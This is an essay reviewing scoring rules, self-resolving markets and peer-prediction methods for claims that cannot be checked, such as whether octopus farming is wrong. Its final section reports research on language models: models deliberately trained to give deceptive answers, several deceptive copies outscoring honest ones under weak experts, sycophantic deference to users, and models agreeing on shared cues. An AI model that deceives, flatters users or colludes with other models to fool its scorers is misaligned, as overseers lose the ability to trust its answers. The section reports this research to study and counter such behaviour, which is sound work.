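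The argument about Anna also has a problem, because it assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. The campaigner might think hard about octopus farming and end up 90% sure that it is wrong, while the fishmonger thinks just as hard and ends up 20% sure. Bob then can't predict what a conscientious forecaster will say unless he knows whether she is more like the campaigner or the fishmonger.

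Karger and colleagues discuss a variant that allows for such divisions. Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought about China and proposed that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. An organiser could likewise ask forecasters what a panel of utilitarians and a panel of Kantians would each conclude about octopus farming. A high score would mean that a forecaster understood both traditions well, which is worth knowing about someone who argues against them. It would not measure how likely she was to be right about octopus farming.

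### Scoring everyone against the last report

In reciprocal scoring, the other team may know no more than the forecaster does. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, make sure that the reference person knows more. Predictors report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the organiser stops the process with a small fixed probability. Let r be the final report, p a predictor's own report and p′ the one just before it. All but the last few predictors earn

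r log(p / p′) + (1 − r) log((1 − p) / (1 − p′)).

This scheme applies the logarithmic rule with the final report in place of the outcome, and pays each predictor for improving on the previous person's prediction. If everyone gives the same uninformative answer, everyone after the first earns nothing. The organiser can also run the scheme as a market in which a contract pays out at the probability the last trader sets.

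The last predictor serves as the reference because she has seen every earlier report and has information of her own. Under the condition that links today's credence to a later one, an honest predictor expects a better-informed person who shares her prior to arrive, on average, at her own current credence, so she does best to report what she believes.

Suppose predictors are asked whether farmed octopuses suffer in their tanks, a question with a factual answer that no instrument can measure. Everyone starts at 50%. Each predictor has read a different study, and each study points to the right answer 75% of the time. A study that finds suffering multiplies the odds by three, and one that finds none divides them by three. The process happens to stop after five reports, and the organiser does not score the last two.

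| Predictor | Her study's finding | Her report | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suffering | 75% | +0.37 |
| 2 | Suffering | 90% | +0.14 |
| 3 | No suffering | 75% | −0.14 |
| 4 | Suffering | 90% | Flat fee |
| 5 | Suffering | 96% | Flat fee |

The third predictor lost even though she was honest, because the later studies contradicted hers. But when she reported, she expected the final report to average 75%, and so expected to gain 0.09. She could have reported 96%, pretending that her study had found suffering. The later predictors would have believed her, and with only two more studies to come, she could have expected to break even. With many more to come, she would have expected to lose about 0.21, because the new studies would gradually have corrected her lie.

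A predictor can score better by lying if the final report comes too soon. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a predictor who believes 49% but could plausibly claim 99%. The next predictor is the last and has almost no information of her own. If the first says 49%, the last says roughly the same, and the first scores −0.69 (before subtracting the score for the previous report). If the first says 99%, the last believes her, and the first scores about −0.06. The logarithmic rule gives a better score for agreeing on a confident answer than for agreeing on an uncertain one.

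The organiser therefore pays the last few predictors a flat fee, so that several people report after each person who is scored. The number of unscored people needed depends on how much the later people know. If they all knew as little as the last person in that example, the lie would stay profitable until there were tens of thousands of them. With the octopus studies, the general theorem guarantees honesty if the organiser leaves six people unscored. To score 20 others on average, he would stop with probability 1/26 after each report. The stopping point has to be random, because a predictor who knew that she was last could set everyone else's pay as she liked.

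### What the proof assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if predictors reason perfectly, care only about their expected pay and share a common prior. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, consider using the method to settle disputes about which arguments are relevant to a decision, and they worry most about the assumption of a common prior. They conclude that the method would not in general reward honesty if predictors came from two populations with different priors. Suppose campaigners are 90% sure that octopus farming is wrong, fishmongers are 20% sure, and neither side learns anything from the other. If the last predictor is equally likely to come from either side and will state her own view, everyone before her would maximize their expected pay by reporting 55%, which none of them believes. Brown and McCormick suggest that people whose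 priors differ only slightly might still be fairly honest.

The predictors' information must also be independent once the truth is fixed. If the first two predictors had read the same study without realising it, they would have reported 75% and then 90%, although the evidence justified only 75%. Everyone after them would have updated from the inflated 90%. Moral convictions often come from shared sources, such as a religion or a national press. Twenty people who grew up with the same source may have little more evidence than one of them, but they would still move the reports as far as twenty independent witnesses would.

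Each report has to reveal what the predictor knew so that the next person can add to it, which leaves the process open to manipulation. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to those who push it back, because bets are eventually paid according to the outcome. Here, pushing back makes money only if the later reports are honest. Random stopping makes any one person unlikely to be the last, but three people who each falsely claim to have read a study that found suffering can move the reports from 50% to 96%. Brown and McCormick add that if accounts are anonymous, one person could also make several of the last trades.

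If the organiser has people he trusts, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest having them report last, although for a moral question this brings back the problem of choosing a judge. They also warn against paying predictors sooner by scoring each report against the one made a fixed number of steps later. If that number is even, predictors can alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. The researchers have not tested the mechanism on people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

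### Three traders and an urn

There is some evidence on a simpler market, in which people trade until a random moment and every bet pays according to the closing price. Such a market might become what Keynes called a beauty contest, where people ignore the question and try to guess what others will guess. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, proposed instead that traders would take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all expect the others to notice.

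They tested this with six people over ten rounds. In each round, three people traded in a self-resolving market and three in an ordinary one. Both groups estimated the probability of drawing a black ball from the same urn. Every minute, the traders learned the colour of another ball drawn at random. The closing prices of the two markets were within 18 percentage points of each other in nine of the ten rounds.

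The self-resolving markets were more accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.012 against 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Nearly all of this difference came from the ninth round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one at 24%, when 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the errors were 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams accept that the experiment was too small to detect a real difference, and they left the question of manipulation to later work. The instructions may also have helped, since they described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability. Even so, the results count against the idea that traders in a market without an outcome must end up only guessing what other traders will guess.

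The traders could easily take the question about the urn literally. They had no stake in the answer beyond their pay, agreed on what would count as evidence, and received more of it every minute.

### When nobody will learn any more

A self-resolving market is pointless for a question on which no later predictor will know more than the first, such as whether a coin that fell into the sea in 1850 landed heads up. The last report will be 50%, or whatever the last person feels like saying, and the earlier predictors have nothing better to forecast. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that every predictor brings at least a minimum amount of new information.

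Another predictor is likely to add more information on some moral questions than on others. Octopus farming is a fairly new issue, and research on what octopuses feel could still change people's minds. Most people with a firm view on abortion have already heard the main arguments, so another predictor may add little beyond the view she started with.

New arguments could keep a moral question open even when the facts are settled. They make no difference in the model, because perfect reasoners have already seen everything that follows from what they know, but real people haven't. If someone points out that the fishmonger's reasons for not eating dogs apply equally to octopuses, he may change his mind without learning any new facts. An argument can serve the same purpose as a study in the sequence above if persuasive arguments are easier to find for true moral claims than for false ones. People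 who doubt this condition will also doubt that the last predictor is any wiser than the first.

A change of fashion is different, because it is just as likely to happen whether or not the farming is wrong. A predictor who expects the change has a reason to report a number she doesn't believe, the same reason as the forecaster who expected the judges of 2050 to eat farmed octopus. Adding more predictors won't correct this, because the fashion affects them all in the same direction.

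A longer series of markets would not remove the problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of five-year markets on whether America's GDP will be higher than China's in 2100. Traders in each market predict the price in the next, and the GDP figures settle the last one. A chain of markets on a moral claim has no such figures at the end, so a fashion that traders expect to last would affect the price in every market.

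*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market where traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and where the evidence, rather than the final report, settles the market. On a moral question, this would at least put the arguments on record, so people could see whether those arguments had changed opinion. Someone would still have to decide which arguments were good. The paper considers using peer prediction for this kind of checking, but warns that the guarantees of peer prediction don't straightforwardly apply when the same people both trade and check.

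An organiser with reports on many claims could also look for fashion by checking whether reports regularly drift towards whatever answer is becoming more common. Such drift would be a warning sign because, if everyone shares a prior and opinions change only in response to new information, nobody can predict which way the next report will move. The test would still miss a fashion that nobody predicted, or a bad argument that happened to persuade people.

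## Have these methods made people more honest or more accurate?

The proofs describe what ideal reasoners would do, so only experiments can show how ordinary people respond. People become more honest if they report what they think more often, and more accurate if their reports are true more often. If a shopper approves of octopus farming but tells a survey that it is wrong, a payment that gets her to say "not wrong" has made her more honest, but it has made her more accurate only if octopus farming is in fact not wrong.

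In his review, Lehmann calls the evidence that the methods promote honesty "limited and generally weak", and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mainly blames the methods' complexity, since a payment rule can't motivate people who don't understand how to earn the money.

### Invented names and coin flips

To test honesty, researchers need questions on which they can detect lies. In experiments that Lehmann reviews, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognised on a list of historical figures, authors and technical terms, some of them invented. They paid some participants a flat fee and told others that honest answers would earn more, without explaining that the Bayesian truth serum would set the payments. Those told that honesty would earn more claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at rejecting the invented ones. In some experiments,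 the researchers also paid a small sum for every item a person claimed to know. This made people on the flat fee exaggerate, but the exaggeration almost vanished among those told that honesty would earn more.

Researchers have also tested these methods on donations, because people often promise more than they give. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether to donate funds to a public good.

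| Group | Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | Barrage and Lee: share voting to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Real donations | 44% | 40% |
| Hypothetical donations | 77% | 81% |
| Hypothetical donations, with the announcement | 47% | 66% |

The announcement removed about nine-tenths of the exaggeration in the first experiment and just over a third in the second. Barrage and Lee found that warning students about the tendency to exaggerate worked just as well, and that the announcement affected only women and inexperienced participants.

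The largest test, by Frank and colleagues (2017), had a total sample of 8,765, according to Schoenegger's *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (2021). People flipped coins and rolled dice at home and reported the results online, with extra pay for heads and high rolls. About half of all flips should be heads, so a large excess of reported heads shows that some people are lying, though not which ones. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm from MIT could detect truthful answers and that the top-scoring third would win a 50-cent bonus. This reduced the excess, while raising other participants' pay by the same average amount did not.

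### The formula or the announcement?

Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" because the organiser says that honesty pays but doesn't explain how. He compares it to an old technique in which psychologists tell people they are connected to a lie detector. He concludes that the announcement works, but that these experiments are mostly not evidence about the formula.

The serum relies on each person's answer being evidence about other people's answers, but the result of one fair coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. Suppose everyone predicts 50% heads, but some people lie and 60% report heads. "Heads" is then more common than predicted and earns an information score of log(0.6/0.5), or +0.18, while "tails" earns −0.22. The formula would reward people who lied by reporting heads, so it can't be what made people more honest in such a case.

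There is a little evidence on the formula itself. Frank and colleagues showed one group their scores after each answer, which added little to the effect of the announcement. Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without the announcement and let people watch their scores change. Participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests they were learning from the scores. However, Schoenegger and Verheyen note in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* that this test had only 27 participants.

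Many experiments also change the incentives by giving a fixed bonus to the top scorers. The proof that the serum rewards honesty assumes that people want the highest average score. Someone who has to finish in the top third to get the bonus may do better to gamble on an answer that will score either very well or very badly.

The clearest test of a mechanism that Lehmann describes uses peer betting, which is related to a simpler scheme called a Bayesian market. In the octopus example, the organiser of a Bayesian market could charge 66p for an asset that pays 1p for each 1% of the pool that buys it. If the others are honest, a judge who thinks the farming is wrong expects the asset to pay 76p and buys it, while the dissenter expects 57p and sells, so each trade reveals the judge's verdict.

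In the experiment, participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could draw marbles from the true box, but they had to do an unpaid task for each draw. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was the best policy. Participants who bet on the real answer did the most tasks, followed by those who bet on their peers' answers, and then those who received a flat fee. Those who did more tasks also guessed more accurately. So a payment based only on other people's answers can make people work harder, and the extra work can make them more accurate.

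In a second study, peer betting led 10% more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease, although participants said they understood the task less well. A separate study found that a Bayesian market had no effect on honesty.

### What psychologists admitted

The best-known use of the serum is a 2012 survey that asked psychologists at major American universities about ten questionable research practices. The researchers invited 5,964 people and 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers gave the rewards to charity. They told one group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation and gave them a link to Prelec's original paper. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

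| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything they had measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early, on finding the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The second and third differences are too large to attribute to chance. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07). The other six practices showed no clear difference. Scientists have little reason to confess to misconduct they haven't committed, so the extra admissions are probably honest, although the researchers couldn't check.

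The serum's theorem can't explain the result, because under the serum honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest. Lehmann points out that the survey also asked what share of offenders would admit to each practice, which presupposes that some would lie.

### Torture, responsibility and equality

People are unlikely to confess falsely to fraud, but they might pretend to hold almost any moral opinion. So if an announcement changes their answers to a moral question, it is hard to know whether the new answers are more honest.

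Schoenegger asked 402 people about seven cases from earlier philosophy experiments, including one on whether torture is permissible and one on moral responsibility. He told about half of them, the truth serum group, that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would earn an extra £1. On torture, 68% of the control group and 70% of the truth serum group chose an answer on the "agree" side of the scale. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on torture (p = 0.21) or moral responsibility (p = 0.45). In his main analysis, they did differ significantly on four other cases, which concerned knowledge, free choice, truth and determinism.

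That analysis treated the control group's answers as an exact benchmark, although another control group would have answered a little differently. A second test, which allowed for chance variation in both groups, found differences on only two cases, about knowledge and truth.

Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the study the following year with 706 new participants. Reviewers approved the methods before anyone collected data, a format called a registered report. This time, none of the seven cases showed a significant difference between the truth serum group and the control group, although the modesty case missed the significance threshold by less than 0.00001. The researchers treat this as a failure to replicate but do not rule out small effects.

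They also asked one group to predict other people's answers without offering any reward for honesty. This group's own answers differed from the control group's on one of the seven cases, which is weak evidence that making predictions changes people's answers. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for the serum, because asking for the predictions it uses to score an opinion could also change that opinion. For example, a judge estimating how many people object to octopus farming may start to think about why they object.

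*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) was another registered report, with 877 participants and ten statements that people might be embarrassed to endorse. Some were moral claims, such as "It is unjust to try to make groups equal." The researchers expected the announcement to make people agree more with such statements, but it made them agree less. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two truth serum groups. One of those groups received its first bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers would pay, but this made no difference.

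None of the four statements about equality showed a clear difference on its own. The clear falls were on statements about men's job prospects, medical care for older people and the productivity of younger workers. Neville and Williams suggest that people who expected an algorithm to examine their answers may have given more respectable ones. They accept that they may have misjudged which answers were respectable. Someone who thinks harder about whether young people are more productive may honestly decide that they aren't.

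Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) had a similar problem when they used choice-matching to ask Warsaw residents how much they would pay for new solar panels. Lehmann explains that the researchers grouped people who named similar amounts and linked their rewards to the group's donations to reforestation. This assumes that people who would pay more for solar panels would also give more to reforestation. Only 54% of survey participants expected that, and 25% expected the opposite. The method raised the amounts people named, but nobody had to pay, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher figures were more honest.

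### When players learn the game

Under the 2005 peer-prediction method, people can earn more by all giving the same answer than by being honest. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would find this out, in the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Players repeatedly received one of two private signals and reported one of two answers, knowing what each combination of reports would pay. They soon began to coordinate on uninformative reports that paid more than the truth. A control group that received a flat fee was more honest.

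Lehmann cautions that the experiment made coordination unusually easy. The payments were simple, and the players had many rounds to learn. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee, because it gives nobody a reason to work. The octopus judges would have to think before they could report honestly, and in a one-off survey they would have no earlier rounds to learn from. A panel that judged claims every week would have more chance to learn which answers pay best.

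Two studies of Peer Truth Serum had better results. One used a version of it for peer grading in a real class, and the other to collect personal data from online workers. Both explained its basic features to participants and found a small but statistically significant improvement in the data.

### Capitals, skin lesions and basketball

Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns the surprisingly popular rule and its successors. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions, and it gave the right answer more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. Lehmann objects that neither kind of vote is among the best ways to combine forecasts, and that the crowds' average answers were not much better than chance.

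Later results are mixed. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original findings, but in their own study the rule did not significantly outperform either kind of vote. In three studies by Rutchick and colleagues (2020), the rule did little better than simpler methods, though the participants had hardly any knowledge to extract. Lee and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict American football results and told them that honest answers would be rewarded. The paper first reported that participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" slightly outperformed media experts, but the corrected results showed them doing slightly worse.

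Newer methods have beaten the rule by using probabilities instead of votes. Chen and colleagues ask people for their own probabilities and ask some of them to predict the crowd's average. In the octopus example, let a be the average probability that the judges give to state A when A holds, and b the average when B holds. A judge who finds the farming wrong gives A a probability of 64% and expects the average to be 53%. The dissenter gives A 17% and expects 44%. So

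0.64a + 0.36b = 0.53 and 0.17a + 0.83b = 0.44,

which gives a value of about 60% for a and 40% for b. The organiser then checks which of these is closer to the judges' actual average. In an experiment on the prices of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, this method was more accurate than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule.

These methods tend to help less as the questions become more realistic. Palley and Soll (2019) used people's predictions of others' answers to correct for information that everyone shares. In a set-up built to match the theory, their method slightly but significantly improved estimates of a coin's bias. It helped less with grocery prices, and on basketball games it reduced the error by only about 1% compared with a simple average.

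Peer-prediction scores can also help identify good forecasters. Wang and colleagues (2021) tried five scoring methods on old forecasting data, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of forecasters each time. The combined forecasts became slightly more accurate in many datasets. Lehmann points out that such analyses can't show whether a mechanism improves reports, because the forecasters didn't know about the mechanism when they made their forecasts.

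### Why the results don't carry over to moral claims

Researchers could measure accuracy in all these tests because the questions had answers they could check. Even the art questions were about what a work cost, not whether it was beautiful. In the experiments on torture and equality, researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they could measure only whether people's answers changed.

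The surprisingly popular rule's success on factual questions is less encouraging for moral ones because the rule works for a reason that doesn't apply to them. On the Philadelphia question, "no" is surprisingly popular because the people who choose it know something the majority doesn't.

A moral view can be surprisingly popular just because people keep quiet about it. Suppose 45% of the pool privately thinks octopus farming is not wrong, but few of them admit it in public, so the average prediction of their share is 30%. In an anonymous poll, "not wrong" would be the surprisingly popular answer even if the people who chose it knew nothing that the others didn't. Where objecting to a cruel custom is dangerous, its opponents may also keep quiet, and the rule would favour their view for the same reason.

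## Do they work when the respondents are language models?

Lehmann blames the weak results with people mainly on payment rules that participants could not understand. A language model doesn't have to understand the rule, because a developer can use the score in training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Models are also cheap to question thousands of times. But many of them learned from much the same text, so they may all make the same mistake. Researchers have used these methods to train models, compare them and combine their answers, with mixed results.

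### Helping a third model guess

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Suppose two models, the source and the target, have answered the same question, and the organiser wants to score the source. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer was, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source earns

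log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

which is positive if its answer made the target's easier to predict. The organiser repeats this for every pairing of source and target, and for every expert if there are several.

The method can handle long answers because a language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and so to any whole text. The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how the target tends to reply, followed by the new question and the source's answer. A program then records the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact words.

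In the octopus example, an expert with the right prior first expects 70% of judges to say "wrong". If the source says "not wrong", the expert lowers that to 57%. The source then scores log(0.433/0.30), or +0.37, if the target also says "not wrong", and log(0.567/0.70), or −0.21, if the target says "wrong". The dissenter expects to score +0.04 by being honest and −0.05 by lying. The incentive is the same as in the 2005 method, because the second term of the formula doesn't depend on what the source says. But the expert supplies the predictions, so the organiser no longer has to work them out from a known prior.

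In slides for a talk on the paper, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why good answers should score well. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four, and the people who set the question for an American college entrance exam in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four.

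### Honesty among models that disagree

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if participants and experts share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. As in Kong and Schoenebeck's framework, honest participants' average score is the mutual information between their answers. Like Prelec's result about the group's total score, the theorem doesn't rule out higher scores from a shared cue.

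A second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that participants and experts draw their priors from the same population, and that those priors don't differ too wildly. Nobody can then expect to gain more than a small amount ε by departing from honesty, as long as the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ on the log-probability of the same answer. In the octopus example, I₀ is 0.37. If judges' estimates of how common a verdict is can differ by a factor of two, L₀ is 0.69. Keeping ε to 0.05 with 95% probability then takes about 1,400 judges and 1,400 experts. Long written answers would need far more of both, because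 |A| would be much larger. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so this theorem can't explain why they worked.

Adding more judges wouldn't help the fishmonger, who expects only 60% of them to share his view. With the expert from the example, he would still expect to score −0.04 for honesty and +0.02 for lying. The proof averages over the participants' priors, so it offers little assurance to someone who knows his own prior is unusual.

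### A very small expert

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They rewrote every question to require a written answer and used the known answers only to check the results.

The training experiment used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The researchers first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Using a model as a judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10 worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

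Peer prediction benefited from using a weak expert. It still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, whereas a judge's ratings were worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict the target's answer unaided, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert relies on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a false one hurts it more.

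The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

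Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The choice of expert is therefore critical, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on tasks with known answers. An organiser scoring moral claims has no such tasks and would have to hope that an expert chosen on mathematics also works on ethics.

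There is some reason to doubt that it would. The researchers compared average scores with average accuracy in each subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' priors differ more outside the sciences.

### When half the group lies

In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive, so the method might have rewarded answers for resembling the majority's. To check this, Qiu and colleagues ran tests with models from different developers and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts still did better than strong ones.

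Other tests were less reassuring. With four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored below the honest copies, but two or three liars scored above them. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still outscored two liars, but the results for three were mixed. The theorems cover only one participant lying alone, and models trained together could learn to lie together.

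According to the slides, a participant also gains nothing by reporting what nobody else knows, a problem familiar from reciprocal scoring. Qiu and colleagues propose large and varied groups to address both problems, but describe such measures as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Sixty-four answers from one model

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train against sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answer to the user's opinion. All the replies came from one model, which answered each question 64 times, with answers that varied because it generates words partly at random. Each true-or-false question came with an opinion from the user, and each reply had to include an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". A program scored the replies against one another and adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

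Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions. After training, it did so on 4%, and the model's accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

Repeated answers from one model fit the serum's assumptions unusually well because they share a prior automatically and are independent once the model and the question are fixed. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that in each reply the model either reports its own belief or copies the user. They prove that copying scores lower on average in a large group, essentially because a copied answer carries no information about what the model believes.

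The predictions have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose 60% of honest replies would be "true", and the predictions average 60%. If the user says "true" and a quarter of the replies copy that answer, the actual share is 70%. "True" then scores log(0.7/0.6), or +0.15, and "false" scores −0.29, so the serum rewards sycophancy until the predictions rise to match the actual share. In four of the five training runs that used some form of the serum, sycophancy rose at first. When the researchers removed the reward for good predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. It no longer deferred to users, but it was right only about half the time.

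They also tried other rewards on the same model.

| Reward used in training | Change in the share of answers that the user's opinion altered |
|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | −19 points |
| Its prediction score alone | −14 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 points |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 points |
| Robust version with a fixed total payment | No change |
| Correct answers | −18 points |

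The robust version has the stronger guarantee for small groups, yet it didn't reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the reward has to be larger for rarer answers, as it is under Prelec's serum and Peer Truth Serum. But the robust version compares each reply with only two others instead of all 64, so its scores may have been too noisy. Mytsyk and colleagues also can't explain why the prediction score worked so well alone, since it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives.

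Each experiment was run only once. When the true-or-false test was repeated on four other small models, three hardly changed. The method also used about 80 times as much computing as training on examples with known answers, and that training reduced the share of altered answers to 1%. The method has the advantage of needing no known answers, but for the same reason it can only lead a model back to the answers it gives without pressure. Accuracy rose because the model had been abandoning correct answers under pressure, and if its original answers had been wrong, the reward would have preserved the errors.

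### Four models reviewing code

Shuo Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* uses the serum to combine answers rather than to train a model. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. When the surprisingly popular rule disagreed with the majority vote, the majority vote was right more often. A smaller test on 150 exam-style questions showed the same pattern.

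Every version of the serum did reduce calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting. Liu explains that the serum pulls extreme confidence towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence but makes some verdicts wrong. Better calibration could help a judge decide how far to trust a panel, but Liu could measure it only because the items had known answers.

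This result is compatible with the serum's success in training. Liu applied the formula to votes that the models had already cast, so it could not make them more honest. Mytsyk and colleagues changed the model, and they needed the serum only to separate the model's belief from the user's. Liu needed it to identify which of several models was right, which is much harder if they all share a mistake. If four models are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the models' predictions of one another can't reveal the errors.

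### Agreement without knowledge

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five models 335 yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, and combined the answers in five ways. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, every method did about as well as guessing. The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at answering correctly, and their stated confidence tracked agreement nearly as closely as it tracked accuracy.

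The surprisingly popular rule did not reliably help, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of the informed minority that it relies on. The paper is inconsistent about one set of 35 expert-level questions. According to the main text, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time, but according to an appendix, the rule produced large gains on the same questions.

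In another test, they showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the four letters were equally common, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule would give such a pair about 0.26 points per question, while honest judges in the octopus example get 0.08. Models can therefore follow a shared cue without coordinating, even when the cue has nothing to do with the question.

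*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It had models choose among twelve solutions to each problem, and agreement across different models was the best method on every test that still left room for improvement. On one mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution whenever one was available. The paper attributes this to models making different mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues likewise found wrong answers more scattered on problems from that competition than on an easier set. Two models that agree on a hard mathematics problem are more likely to be right because there are many wrong answers they could have given. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The same is true of judging octopus farming "wrong" or "not wrong", if either verdict is correct.

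Discussion between models may not correct a shared mistake. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models could reach confident agreement on false claims through discussion. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, so using better models may not fix this.

### Training a model to agree with itself

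Peer prediction compares different respondents' answers to one question. A related method compares one model's answers to many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of statements as true or false and then trained it on its own labels. Their program searches for the labels that maximise

α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − the number of contradictions,

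where xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label and α is a weight. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, much as judges can earn a high score by all saying "wrong". The second part discourages this by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked "true".

This training reached 77% accuracy at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78% for training on correct labels. It reached 91% on common misconceptions, compared with 92%. Wen and colleagues also tested it on choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, where it reached 68%, compared with 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels. But it did no better than guessing at which poems they preferred when they secretly favored those that mentioned the sun. Mentioning the sun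 has no ordinary connection to a poem's quality, so training the model to label consistently couldn't teach it that preference.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this method, debate and several others as ways of making a model's answers fit together. It proves that such methods work if the original model is already a good approximation to whatever produced the data. That condition is hard to interpret for ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian could each label a thousand moral claims so consistently that any one label could be predicted from the rest. The search would favour whichever system the model predicted more accurately, which depends on its training data.

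A forum post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, extends the measure to written answers, including those to difficult conceptual questions. Models whose answers were more predictable from one another tended to rank higher on a public leaderboard based on users' votes. But training a model on one measure of truth-seeking seldom improved its results on another, and no such training made its forecasts more accurate.

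### The missing moral test

No published study appears to have tried peer prediction or the truth serum on language models' verdicts about disputed moral claims. Mytsyk and colleagues came closest, with 200 "ethical" dialogues they adapted, in which a user presses a stereotype over five turns. They counted "false", which rejects the stereotype, as the right answer every time, so a model that always said "false" would get full marks. For harmlessness, Wen and colleagues used the majority view of four human raters as the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues mention moral progress only as a question for later research, asking what follows from the fact that past and future people are not equally able to predict each other's thoughts.

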